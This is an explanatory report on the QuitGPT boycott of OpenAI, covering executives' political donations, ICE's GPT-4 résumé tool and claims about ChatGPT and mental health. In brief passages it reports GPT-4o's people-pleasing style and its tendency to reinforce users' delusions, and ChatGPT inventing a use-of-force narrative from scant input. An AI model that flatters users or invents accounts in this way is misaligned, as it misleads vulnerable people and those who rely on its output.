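OpenAI says it has not given to super PACs and that its executives' donations are personal, according to Everything-PR. On this view, people who cancel are punishing a whole company for donations its president and his wife made with their own money.

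As Bregman pointed out in the Irish Examiner, Brockman told Wired that the donations served OpenAI's mission, which weakens this defence. Customers can reasonably object to a company's leaders as well as its policies, and colleagues who had no say in the gift could urge Brockman not to make another. But OpenAI's board probably couldn't order its executives to stop donating, because California law generally forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. Brockman and the others would have to agree to stop.

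Another problem is that OpenAI is a private company, so nobody can measure daily changes in its share price, as King did for other companies. Galloway had said the clearest sign of success would be executives mentioning the campaign on earnings calls, but OpenAI doesn't hold public calls to discuss its results with investors.

OpenAI is a private company, but it still needs a great deal of money from investors. Tom's Guide reported in June that the company had confidentially filed paperwork that could lead to a share listing. A company that hopes to sell shares to the public has to tell buyers about risks to its business, and has good reason to avoid a long public quarrel with its customers. Until OpenAI lists, though, the organisers will struggle to show other companies how much damage they have done, which they need to do to make an example of it.

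### Could a free user who leaves save OpenAI money?

Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, but OpenAI pays for the computing power used to answer them. The company may therefore save money when a free user leaves.

The table below shows how this could work. Only the $20 subscription price is a real figure. OpenAI doesn't publish what it spends on each user, so the table uses assumed monthly spending of $10 on a Plus subscriber and $1 on a free user. It also uses an assumed $2 a month in revenue from a free user who sees advertisements, which OpenAI was testing by March.

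| What happens | Monthly revenue lost | Monthly costs saved | Effect on OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Plus subscriber leaves | $20 | $10 | Loses $10 |
| A Plus subscriber moves to the free version, without advertisements | $20 | $9 | Loses $11 |
| A free user leaves, without advertisements | $0 | $1 | Saves $1 |
| A free user leaves, with advertisements | $2 | $1 | Loses $1 |

On these assumptions, and without advertisements, OpenAI would save as much when ten free users left as it would lose when one subscriber did. If QuitGPT persuaded more than ten free users to leave for every subscriber, it would improve OpenAI's finances. Subscribers who cancelled but kept using the free version would cost the company slightly more than those who left completely. Other assumptions would give other amounts, but a free user's departure costs OpenAI money directly only if the company earns more from showing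 that person advertisements than it spends on answering them.

Free users also help OpenAI by adding to the weekly user total it publishes, and some later subscribe. About one ChatGPT user in eighteen pays. If a free user had the same chance of becoming a Plus subscriber, that chance would be worth about 56 cents a month to OpenAI in this example, which is still less than the dollar it saves when the person leaves. Before ChatGPT had advertisements, a free user could probably have hurt the company more by persuading one subscriber to cancel than by deleting the app.

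## What did OpenAI's leaders give to Trump and to AI super PACs?

In the autumn of 2025, Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million to MAGA Inc. and $25 million to Leading the Future. They had never before made political gifts close to that size. Greg Brockman's largest federal contribution before that September was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's 2016 presidential campaign, according to NOTUS.

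Sam Altman gave far less, donating $1 million of his own money to the fund for Trump's January 2025 inauguration. Tools for Humanity, an identity-verification company he co-founded, has reportedly given $5 million to MAGA Inc.

### The gift to MAGA Inc.

The Brockmans each gave MAGA Inc. $12.5 million in September 2025, according to an NBC News review of FEC records summarised in Particle.news' *Tech and AI Executives Lead 2025 Mega-Donations to MAGA Inc*. News Channel Nebraska's *Trump's super PAC builds a nearly $300 million cash stockpile* noted that together they supplied nearly a quarter of the $102 million the committee raised in the second half of the year. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) reported that more than half of that total came from three sources. The other two were Foris DAX, which operates the Crypto.com exchange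 and gave $20 million, and the investor Konstantin Sokolov, who gave $11 million.

Gifts of this size are normal for MAGA Inc. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, found that 96 per cent of its money came from donors of $1 million or more, and that many of them stood to benefit from Trump's policies. *How MAGA Inc. raised so much money* (Crosby and Sims, 2026) also found that many large donors wanted favourable treatment from the administration or had recently received it.

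OpenAI had plenty to gain from a friendly government, but that doesn't show that the Brockmans' money bought anything. The White House already favoured light regulation of AI in August 2025, a month before the Brockmans donated.

Trump does not legally control MAGA Inc., but he said of its funds, "This is my money that I control," according to Crosby and Sims. The remark makes it harder to argue that the Brockmans gave to an independent group that happened to support him.

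According to PaidForPolitics' *Who funds MAGA INC.?*, MAGA Inc. also has a second account, from which it can give directly to campaigns. Federal law limits each person's contributions to that account to $5,000 a year, so almost all of the Brockmans' money must have gone into the unlimited account.

MAGA Inc. reported in its *FEC Form 3X* (2026), filed on 3 December, that it had spent $471.2 million since the start of the year and had $3.5 million left in late November. Only $42.4 million went on independent expenditures for or against candidates. The committee listed the other $428.8 million under "other disbursements", a heading that shows little about what the money bought.

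PaidForPolitics calculated that only 1 per cent of MAGA Inc.'s general-election money backed winners. The committee spent $30.1 million against James Talarico, a Democrat who won a Senate seat in Texas. It pools its donations, so nobody can trace the Brockmans' share to particular advertisements.

### Was Brockman "Trump's biggest donor"?

QuitGPT's slogan is true only for one six-month period, and only if the couple count as one donor. The answer changes with the period and the method of counting:

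| What is counted | Largest donor | The Brockmans |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts to MAGA Inc., July to December 2025, with the couple as one donor | The Brockmans, $25 million | $25 million |
| The same gifts, with each spouse as a separate donor | Crypto.com's operator, $20 million | $12.5 million each |
| Gifts to MAGA Inc. in all of 2025 | Crypto.com's operator, $30 million | $25 million |
| Spending to help Trump and other Republicans in the 2024 elections | Elon Musk, more than $250 million | No comparable gift |

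The slogan probably came from a fair reading of early headlines about MAGA Inc.'s year-end filing. Many readers would have had no reason to look up donations from the first half of 2025, when Crypto.com's operator gave the $10 million that put it ahead for the year.

But the error lasted. In June 2026 Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) was still calling Brockman the committee's top donor of 2025.

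Even the full-year ranking may omit some donors. MAGA Inc. received more than $21 million from a group that does not disclose its own donors, according to the Brennan Center. The Brockmans gave more than that group did.

### "26 times more than any other major AI company"

QuitGPT's other slogan about donations has bigger problems. The campaign added the Brockmans' $25 million to Altman's $1 million and compared the total with the $1 million gifts of other technology companies. Strictly, $26 million is 26 times as much as $1 million, or 25 times more, but it matters much more that the campaign compared donations from individuals with donations from companies.

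All $26 million came from individuals, while the gifts it is compared with came from companies. OpenAI itself gave Trump nothing. A comparison that counts the personal gifts of company leaders also has to include Musk, who owned the AI company xAI and had spent about ten times as much as the Brockmans on electing Trump and other Republicans.

QuitGPT could reply that Musk gave most of his money before Trump took office, and that the slogan was about the period since. But the same reasoning would count against including Altman's gift, because the inaugural fund was also collecting money before Trump took office. QuitGPT could also say that xAI was not a "major" AI company, but xAI's Grok was one of ChatGPT's better-known competitors.

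The slogan's total also excludes the reported $5 million from Tools for Humanity. Adding it would raise the total to $31 million, but Tools for Humanity is a separate company, so counting its money as OpenAI's would make the comparison even less consistent.

The slogan "Trump's biggest donor" was true of one filing. The second slogan is less accurate, because OpenAI did not give 26 times as much as any other AI company under any consistent way of counting.

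### Why Brockman said he gave

Brockman has said his donations were meant to support AI. Field reported in *OpenAI’s president is a Trump mega-donor* that Brockman said he began "getting involved politically" in 2025. Particle.news reported that he praised Trump's engagement with the technology industry in a December 2025 post on X.

In a Wired interview reported by Gizmodo, Brockman presented himself as an apolitical founder who thought AI would be the most important thing humanity had ever made. He said he cared most about getting it right and making it benefit everyone. He wanted the government to support AI at a time when the public was turning against it. He would not comment on ICE.

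This explains the gift to Leading the Future, which works only on AI policy, better than the gift to MAGA Inc. MAGA Inc. is Trump's super PAC and exists to support all of his politics, including immigration enforcement, so a donor who likes only his approach to AI still helps pay for the rest. QuitGPT objected to this, and Brockman, who refused to discuss ICE, did not answer the objection.

In his defence, anyone who wanted to influence American AI policy in 2025 had to deal with the Trump administration. His gift does not show that he supported deportations or wanted federal agents in Minneapolis, and he made it months before the killings there.

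### Leading the Future

Leading the Future started in August 2025 as a $100 million network of political groups, Fortune (2025) reported. It supports friendly candidates from both parties and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

The network has one super PAC for Republican candidates and another for Democrats. Its nonprofit arm, Build American AI, does not have to name its donors.

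Much of the $100 million had only been promised when the network launched. The network had raised $50.8 million by the end of 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz had given $12.5 million each, so they and the Brockmans accounted for nearly all of the money raised.

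By June 2026 the Brockmans' share had fallen to about a third of $75 million, according to The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against the power of large technology companies. Andreessen and Horowitz eventually doubled their gifts to $25 million each, and the Brockmans had promised to double theirs too.

The network's most expensive race was the June primary in New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Public First, a rival network that favours stronger regulation, spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

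Yet it had by then endorsed the RAISE Act itself, as Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* reported in June. After the New York vote, Fortune (2026) concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money across 35 elections.

The network then became more cautious. It had $31 million in July, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026), but spent only about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, to support Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. MAGA Inc. had spent another $828,000 supporting Graham, so the Brockmans may have helped fund her outside support through both groups.

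Shortly before election day, Sledge (2026) calculated in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5 per cent of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Candidates in safe seats win with or without a super PAC's help, so a high success rate is easy to achieve and is little evidence that the spending changed results.

White (2026) found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that candidates backed by Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model, won all 74 races in which they were favourites but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White also found that most of the money that crypto and AI super PACs spent in competitive races went to losing candidates.

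These results don't prove that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and most Republicans in the closest races lost, regardless of which AI network had supported them. Some of Leading the Future's candidates would surely have lost even without its support. But the group had hoped to make politicians afraid of opposing the industry, and these results gave politicians little reason to be afraid. Even Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported.

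### Was any of this OpenAI's money?

OpenAI has always said that it was not funding super PACs. In February, Gold reported for CNN in *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs* that Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, had written a memo to staff about political giving. Lehane wrote that employees could support whomever they liked, but that OpenAI itself would not give to political groups any time soon. He told CNN that the company wanted to keep control of its political spending.

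On 1 June, OpenAI said in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) that it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns. It also said that it did not direct Leading the Future or have "visibility into their operations".

There is no evidence that OpenAI's money went to Leading the Future, but the company had closer ties to the network than the statement suggests. Lehane was among those who advised on setting it up. People in AI policy circles also believe that he chose Josh Vlasto, one of its two leaders, and neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied this when Transformer asked.

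In May, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer by text message that four entities funded his work and that OpenAI was "just one of them". He later said the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that neither it nor its affiliates had ever received money from OpenAI and that its two leaders made all the decisions. OpenAI said Lehane had no current role.

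Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. If so, the denials could be true even though Leamer, the head of the network's nonprofit arm, thought of Brockman's gift as OpenAI's. OpenAI also said that the Brockmans had not donated to Build American AI, but Leamer said that Leading the Future funded the group, so the Brockmans' money could have reached it that way.

Transformer also noted that the network's positions had moved with OpenAI's. Build American AI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, soon after OpenAI did. This could be a sign of influence, but the bill had already passed by then, so the group had little left to gain from opposing it.

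OpenAI does fund one political committee, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition, which campaigns in California for rules on children's use of AI. OpenAI pledged $10 million to the coalition and in April 2026 was its only funder. The coalition grew out of a ballot measure that OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, proposed together in January. Critics said the measure would shield AI companies from liability, and its backers put it on hold to negotiate with state legislators instead.

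Some organisations that the coalition approached in March said they hadn't known how deeply OpenAI was involved. At least two left when they found out.

None of this money went to Trump or to a federal super PAC, so it doesn't contradict the wording of OpenAI's June statement about super PACs. It also fits Lehane's explanation, since a sole funder has a lot of control. But in the same statement OpenAI called on groups that campaign on AI to "be honest about whom they represent", a standard its own coalition had failed to meet only weeks earlier.

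### Did the Brockmans give again after the boycott began?

They did not make their second gift to Leading the Future. The super PAC had told The New York Times in February that another $25 million would arrive in the first quarter of 2026. The money had not arrived by the end of June, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026), which drew on reporting by the Times and The Wall Street Journal.

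Brockman explained his decision in a Slack message to OpenAI's staff in June, ten days after the company's statement. He wrote that he felt terrible that the group "keeps reflecting on the company" and had become such a distraction. *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026) includes a longer quotation, in which he said he had been "thinking hard about how to turn the ship on it". He and his wife had no plans to give more "at this time". He never announced the decision publicly, and the Times revealed it on 30 September.

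Brockman's colleagues were probably the main reason he backed down. In May, OpenAI employees pressed Lehane at a tense meeting to clarify the company's relationship with the super PAC. In *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down*, Lovely (2026) credited them with the reversal, citing internal Slack messages. In July, after Brockman's message, a group of employees said they would give more than $200,000 to the Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC set up to counter Leading the Future.

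Brockman may also have had his own doubts. He said in a May interview that he did not agree with all of the group's spending decisions. The Guardrails Alliance attributed his reversal to pressure from both inside and outside OpenAI, so customers' complaints may have contributed.

It is less clear whether the Brockmans gave more to MAGA Inc. The committee reported raising another $170.3 million between 1 January and 23 November 2026, but that total does not identify the donors. PaidForPolitics lists Crypto.com's operator and Miriam Adelson, a longtime Republican donor, as MAGA Inc.'s biggest donors of the election cycle, so a smaller second gift from the Brockmans would not stand out. Yildirim mentioned no new gift, but was writing about Leading the Future. The published parts of Brockman's June message were also about Leading the Future and contain no promise to stop giving to MAGA Inc.

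## What OpenAI technology did ICE use?

QuitGPT's other main complaint, about ICE, rests on a single entry in the annual inventory of AI uses published by DHS, ICE's parent department. DHS published the inventory on 28 January 2026, around the time the boycott began. The entry was for an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool", which used OpenAI's GPT-4 to review résumés and score candidates, according to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security*. ICE had started using the tool earlier that month.

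OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March 2023, so the model was nearly three years old. The tool was a small part of ICE's use of AI. DHS listed 238 AI uses, including 51 at ICE, where the number had almost doubled in a year, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI*.

Some of the other 50 were much more directly involved in arrests and deportations. ELITE, made by the data company Palantir, helps deportation officers extract information from criminal records and warrants. Mobile Fortify, a phone app, compares people's faces and fingerprints with government records. FedScoop did not connect either tool with OpenAI. But ICE also used a Palantir product to sort incoming tips with "commercially available" language models. FedScoop did not name those models, which could have come from OpenAI or a competitor.

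In February 2025, DHS's inspector general found that the department had at first left 66 uses out of these inventories, including ICE's facial recognition system, Nextgov/FCW reported. ICE may therefore have used OpenAI's models for more than the résumé tool.

### What does "high-impact" oblige an agency to do?

DHS classified the résumé tool as "high-impact". The term comes from an April 2025 memo by the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. A use of AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. These include decisions about access to employment, according to the consultancy ML Strategies (2025).

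An agency that uses high-impact AI has to do several things, which FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* lists:

- test the system before putting it to use
- assess its likely effects
- monitor it for harm
- train the people who operate it
- have a fail-safe that limits the damage if it goes wrong
- offer a consistent way to appeal
- let users give feedback

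For a hiring tool, this might mean checking that GPT-4 doesn't give older applicants lower scores, and letting applicants who score badly ask a person to review their application.

In January ICE was using the tool on applicants while still carrying out tests that it was supposed to complete first. The impact assessment, independent review and monitoring plan were also incomplete.

This probably didn't break the rules yet, because OMB had given agencies until 3 April 2026 to comply. After that, they had to "safely discontinue" any high-impact use that didn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement, but the agency had to publish the waiver and report it to OMB, according to the law firm Wiley's *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*. Small, short pilots were also exempt.

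DHS could have tried to avoid these duties. Agencies may decide that a use OMB presumes to be high-impact is not, and DHS had done this for 46 of its active uses, including ELITE. It argued that ELITE only produced address data and that officers did not base decisions mainly on it. DHS made no such argument for the résumé tool, which suggests that the scores mattered in deciding whom to hire.

### Recruits with "officer" on their résumés

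This story is easily confused with another about ICE, AI and résumés that came out the same month. NBC News reported in *ICE error meant some recruits were sent into field offices* (2026), citing two law enforcement officials, that an AI error had sent many new recruits to field offices without proper training.

ICE was trying to hire 10,000 officers by the end of 2025. It gave recruits with police experience four weeks of online training and sent everyone else on an eight-week course in Georgia. An AI tool meant to identify the experienced recruits instead picked out people whose résumés contained the word "officer", such as compliance officers and applicants who wrote that they hoped to become ICE officers. ICE noticed the mistake in mid-autumn, started reviewing résumés by hand and called the affected recruits back for full training, according to Police1's *AI screening error led to ICE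 hires being deployed while undertrained*.

The officials did not know how many undertrained recruits had reached the field. Gizmodo's *AI Tool Reportedly Sent ICE Recruits Into the Field Without Proper Training* reported that most new applicants had been marked as experienced officers before anyone noticed. The Daily Beast's *ICE Barbie’s Recruitment Blitz Hit by Embarrassing Tech Error* reported that DHS replied with a much smaller figure, about 200 of 12,000 hires. Both could be right, since most applicants were never hired and ICE may have caught many of the errors before sending anyone out.

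FedScoop said it was unclear whether the tool that made this mistake was the GPT-4 tool in the inventory. The dates suggest that it wasn't, because ICE found the error in autumn 2025 and DHS gave January 2026 as the start of the GPT-4 tool. If GPT-4 had made the mistake, QuitGPT's case would be much stronger, because an OpenAI model would have helped to put armed officers on the streets without the training they needed.

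MeriTalk reported another account of ICE using AI on résumés. Dustin Goetz, the agency's chief information officer, told a conference that his office had received about 60,000 applications and had used AI to get through the résumés in three or four days. He said a person still checked the results. He was speaking before 2026, so this too seems to have happened before the listed tool began.

| | Tool in the DHS inventory | Tool in NBC's story | AI that Goetz described |
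|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Score candidates | Identify recruits with police experience | Sift about 60,000 applications |
| When ICE used it | From January 2026 | Autumn 2025 | Apparently before 2026 |
| Model | GPT-4 | Not named | Not named |

The mistake also suggests the tool did not use GPT-4, which can normally tell a compliance officer from a police officer. It looks more like an error by keyword-search software, though badly written instructions could have led a better model to make the same mistake.

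The dates in the inventory are not entirely reliable, however. In January DHS listed an ICE translation tool as not yet in use, but in July it corrected the entry to give a start date of June 2025, as FedScoop noted. ICE could have made a similar error with the résumé tool. The two tools are probably different, but only ICE or its supplier could confirm this.

### Why did ICE retire the GPT-4 tool?

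ICE had stopped using the tool by July 2026. DHS marked it as retired in that month's inventory update, which came more than three months after OMB's deadline. FedScoop reported no official reason, and DHS did not respond to its questions.

The deadline is the most obvious explanation. In January, ICE still had a lot of work to do on the tool's safeguards, and it was supposed to stop using it if that work wasn't finished by 3 April. ICE may also have had less use for the tool once its hiring surge was over. The NBC story could have made officials wary of letting any AI screen applicants, even if a different tool was to blame. Wade Billings, a co-founder of the Theia Institute, a think tank, told FedScoop that AI résumé-screening tools are biased and reward applicants who know how to write for them, but he did not say this was why ICE had stopped.

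There is no good evidence that QuitGPT influenced ICE's decision to retire the tool. FedScoop's July coverage did not mention the boycott. *ICE plans AI assistant to have role in use case development* (Wilkinson, 2026), a September article that again listed the tool as retired, did not mention it either. In the same period, ICE retired another high-impact tool, the "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to estimate how likely immigrants were to abscond while their cases were pending. A boycott of OpenAI is unlikely to explain that decision, because ICE introduced the Hurricane Score years before GPT-4 existed.

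The boycott targeted OpenAI, and ICE had no particular reason to care about ChatGPT's subscribers. Cancellations could probably have ended ICE's use of the tool only if OpenAI had withdrawn its model or asked ICE to stop, and nobody has reported that it did either. ICE did stop using the tool that QuitGPT's supporters objected to, but they can't fairly claim to have caused this.

### A use-of-force report written with ChatGPT

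The other documented use is more troubling, though it may not have involved ICE. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued an opinion on how immigration agents had treated protesters and journalists there. In a footnote, she described body-camera footage of an agent asking ChatGPT to write the narrative for a report from several images and a brief sentence about the encounter.

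Agents write these reports to explain why they used force. Ellis had found that some contradicted the footage, and she wrote that using ChatGPT "may explain the inaccuracy of these reports". Lauer (2025), in *ICE agents using AI ‘may explain the inaccuracy of these reports’*, reported for the Associated Press that courts judge whether force was justified largely from the perspective of the officer who used it. ChatGPT had only one sentence of that perspective, so it would have had to invent the rest. Ian Adams, a criminologist at the University of South Carolina, called this "the worst of all worlds".

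News reports disagree about which agency employed the agent:

- Fortune put "ICE agents" in the headline when it republished Lauer's article, but the article itself refers only to immigration agents.
- Gizmodo said it was an ICE agent, in a passing remark two months later.
- Fox 32 Chicago's *Judge's 200-page report reveals new details on federal immigration crackdown in Chicago* said it was an agent of Customs and Border Protection.

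Fox 32 is the most convincing of the three because its reporters were writing about the opinion itself and named the agency in the text. Much of the opinion also concerned the Border Patrol, part of Customs and Border Protection. Ellis found the testimony of Gregory Bovino, the Border Patrol chief who led the operation, "not credible". The agent therefore probably didn't work for ICE, although the footnote as reported isn't conclusive.

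It is also unclear how the agent accessed ChatGPT. He may have used the public version. Katie Kinsey, of the Policing Project at New York University, told Lauer that if so, he lost control of the images as soon as he uploaded them. DHS did not respond to the Associated Press's request for comment, and it was unclear whether the department had any rules on agents' use of AI.

OpenAI's responsibility is different here. Anyone can open the public version of ChatGPT, so OpenAI may not have known that an agent was using it to write a police report. It could forbid this in its terms of use but would struggle to detect it. An agency sets up a résumé tool deliberately, with a supplier that knows who its customer is. However, a false account of why an agent used force can do more harm to someone than a low score on a job application.

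### Did ICE get GPT-4 from OpenAI or from Microsoft?

ICE's supplier may have been Microsoft rather than OpenAI. Government agencies can also get OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service. Microsoft runs the models on its own computers, and the agency signs a contract with Microsoft, pays it and accepts its terms. OpenAI has no direct dealings with the agency and may not know how the agency uses the models.

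DHS was a likely customer for this service. In *Usage of Microsoft Azure and Azure's OpenAI Service*, Heeter (2023) asked the department for records about it. The request noted that DHS already used Azure and that Microsoft had announced plans to add OpenAI's technology to its government services, but it doesn't show that any such records exist. FedScoop named the model behind the résumé tool but not the supplier, so ICE could have used either route.

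ICE's translation tool involved Azure, but Azure also offers translation software that OpenAI did not make. The translation tool is separate from the résumé tool, so we can learn little about one from the other.

If ICE got OpenAI's model through Microsoft, OpenAI had less control over the tool than QuitGPT's supporters probably imagined. OpenAI would still bear some responsibility, because it chose to let Microsoft sell its models to the government. But the boycott would have punished OpenAI and not Microsoft, which sold the model to ICE.

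ICE could also get ChatGPT directly from OpenAI. Under a deal with the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for the whole government, any federal agency could have ChatGPT for $1 until the end of September 2026. A new agreement runs to the end of 2028 and charges agencies for what they use, at half the normal price. Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that agencies can buy from OpenAI, from resellers or through cloud marketplaces. OpenAI said that more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT. Kelley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use* that in August 2026 OpenAI made its GPT-5.6 models available to agencies through a version of ChatGPT that meets federal security standards.

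These agreements would allow ICE to use ChatGPT, but they don't show that it does. Will did not name DHS or ICE as a customer.

In 2024, under President Biden, DHS announced three AI pilot programmes in partnership with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to a Verge article that Techyes republished. One was at Homeland Security Investigations, the part of ICE that investigates crimes such as child exploitation and drug smuggling. The article does not specify which company's model that pilot would use.

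None of this coverage mentions a contract between OpenAI and ICE, though that doesn't rule one out. Federal purchasing records would be the best place to look, but they might not mention OpenAI if ICE bought GPT-4 from a reseller or a cloud company.

ICE may also use OpenAI's models in future. It has been building STELLA, a platform where its developers will be able to use large language models to create new tools. When Wilkinson's publication asked which outside AI companies were involved, ICE did not name them and said it was still finalising the models. Wilkinson (2026), in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*, reported that DHS adopted a new AI policy in October that lets its chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the bans on certain uses. If ICE builds another hiring tool, DHS could exempt it from the department's rules.

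### Is it fair to say "their tech powers ICE"?

Mark Ruffalo's phrase is partly true. ICE did use an OpenAI model to sort résumés, and this matters because an agency under orders to deport more people needs more officers. Goetz himself connected the fast sorting with the administration's wish for "as many boots on the ground as possible". People who oppose what those officers do can reasonably object to helping ICE recruit them.

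ICE doesn't seem to depend on OpenAI, though "powers" implies that it does. The tool was one of 51 uses of AI, and ICE stopped using it within about six months. It also came too late to help much with the hiring surge. ICE was supposed to have its 10,000 new officers by the end of 2025, but it began using the tool in January 2026, when DHS was already citing 12,000 hires. This objection would be weaker if ICE had started using GPT-4 earlier than DHS stated.

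In February, the slogan described a tool that ICE was using, but DHS listed that tool as retired in July. The past tense "powered" would now be more accurate, though ICE may use OpenAI's models in other ways that it has not disclosed. A more careful claim would be that ICE used an OpenAI model to score job applicants in early 2026.

QuitGPT's heading "Stop Funding ICE and Authoritarianism" is less accurate. Congress funds ICE, and if ICE paid for the résumé tool, the money went to OpenAI or another supplier. The organisers may have meant that the Brockmans' donation helped a president who was expanding the agency, which is a fair point but unrelated to GPT-4.

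### Altman's message about ICE

Two days before DHS published the inventory, Sam Altman criticised ICE in a message to all OpenAI employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman, Amodei Join Tech Workers Decrying Minnesota Violence* (2026). "What's happening with ICE is going too far," he wrote on 26 January, after the second of the killings in Minneapolis. He distinguished deporting violent criminals from what ICE was doing, and wrote that Americans had a duty to "push back against overreach".

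Altman also praised Trump as "a very strong leader" and hoped he would unite the country. In *Sam Altman reportedly says ICE ‘is going too far’ while praising Trump*, Munis (2026) reported for Fortune that hundreds of employees reacted with hearts and other approving emojis. Altman said he had spoken to administration officials that day. In the autumn, he had tried to persuade Trump not to send a large immigration operation to San Francisco, where OpenAI is based.

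Unlike Greg Brockman, who would not discuss ICE at all, Altman discussed it in a private message, which became public only because The New York Times obtained it. He also wrote in the message that OpenAI would not be making "a lot of performative statements" about politics.

The week before, hundreds of tech workers, including several from OpenAI, had signed a petition demanding that chief executives speak out against ICE's violence, call the White House and cancel their contracts with the agency. Altman had spoken out, but only in a message to his staff, and had been in touch with the administration. In the published parts of the message, he said nothing about contracts or whether ICE should be using OpenAI's models. By then ICE had been scoring job applicants with GPT-4 for up to three and a half weeks, though Altman may not have known.

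## What else did the campaign hold against OpenAI?

Besides the donations and ICE, QuitGPT listed five complaints on its February website. It accused ChatGPT of triggering psychosis and making people emotionally dependent. It also objected to OpenAI's advertisements, data centres and move away from its nonprofit mission. Many customers were annoyed with ChatGPT for other reasons at the time, such as its preachy tone, so it is harder to tell how many left because of politics.

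### Half a million users with signs of psychosis or mania

QuitGPT wrote that OpenAI itself estimated that about half a million weekly users showed signs of mania or psychosis. OpenAI had published a rate rather than a number of people. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) put the share of weekly users who showed "possible signs" of a psychosis or mania emergency at around 0.07 per cent. Sam Altman had recently said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, as Raicu, who directs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, noted. The calculation is simple:

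800,000,000 × 0.0007 = 560,000

The Decoder published the same total, so QuitGPT had rounded it down slightly. At the same rate, the 900 million weekly users OpenAI reported in February would give 630,000.

The rate is uncertain because conversations like these are rare and OpenAI's system flags some of them by mistake. The company compared this to testing for a rare disease. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, and the test catches everyone who has it but wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, then among a million people it would flag 100 who were ill and about 1,000 who were not. OpenAI did not say how many of its flagged users were false alarms. Its system may also have missed people who were ill but showed no sign of it in their messages.

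QuitGPT put the figure under the heading "Triggering Psychosis & Breaks from Reality", which implies that ChatGPT caused the illness. OpenAI had estimated how many people showed signs of illness while using ChatGPT, whatever the cause. Among 800 million people, many would be ill anyway. QuitGPT also pointed to psychiatrists documenting "AI psychosis". Their cases are a good reason to worry that chatbots make some people's delusions worse, but they can't show how often this happens.

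The campaign left out a larger number from the same announcement. OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users, or 1.2 million out of 800 million, had conversations that included explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. Some users showed signs of more than one problem, so the two totals can't be added.

QuitGPT also said that independent testing had found GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, to be among the worst for reinforcing delusions. OpenAI's own tests suggest that GPT-4o was worse than what replaced it, though they don't compare it with other companies' models. Clinicians who reviewed replies to difficult mental health conversations found 39 per cent fewer undesirable ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. But the version of GPT-5 released in August met the company's standards in only 27 per cent of deliberately hard test conversations, compared with 92 per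 cent after the update.

### Is one American in five dating a chatbot?

Among its evidence for emotional dependence, QuitGPT claimed that nearly one in five Americans had used AI for romantic companionship. The figure comes from a survey of nearly 3,000 adults by researchers at Brigham Young University. *Counterfeit Connections*, published by the Institute for Family Studies, reports that 19 per cent said they had chatted with an AI system meant to simulate a romantic partner. The question was about companion apps made for this purpose, not ChatGPT, and the figure includes people who had tried one only once.

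Even 19 per cent may be too high for the country as a whole, because the researchers surveyed extra young adults, who use these apps the most. Among people aged 18 to 30, 31 per cent of men and 23 per cent of women had tried one, compared with 15 per cent of older men and 10 per cent of older women. Young adults are only about a fifth of the adult population, and at that share these rates would give a total of about 15 per cent. To reach 19 per cent, young adults would have to be nearly half of the sample.

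Regular use is less common. A Gallup survey found that 10 per cent of people aged 18 to 28 interacted with an AI boyfriend or girlfriend at least once a month, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Simulated Soulmates*.

OpenAI's October announcement is more relevant to ChatGPT. The company estimated that 0.15 per cent of weekly users showed "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment" to the chatbot. That is about one user in 670, far fewer than one in five, but still 1.2 million people.

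### The Keep4o protest

QuitGPT also cited users' reaction to the removal of GPT-4o as evidence of dependence. Some users had grown attached to the model's people-pleasing style (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). When OpenAI removed it on 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 launched, users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days, OpenAI brought it back for paying subscribers. Altman admitted that the company had "totally screwed up" the launch (Roytburg, *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*, 2025).

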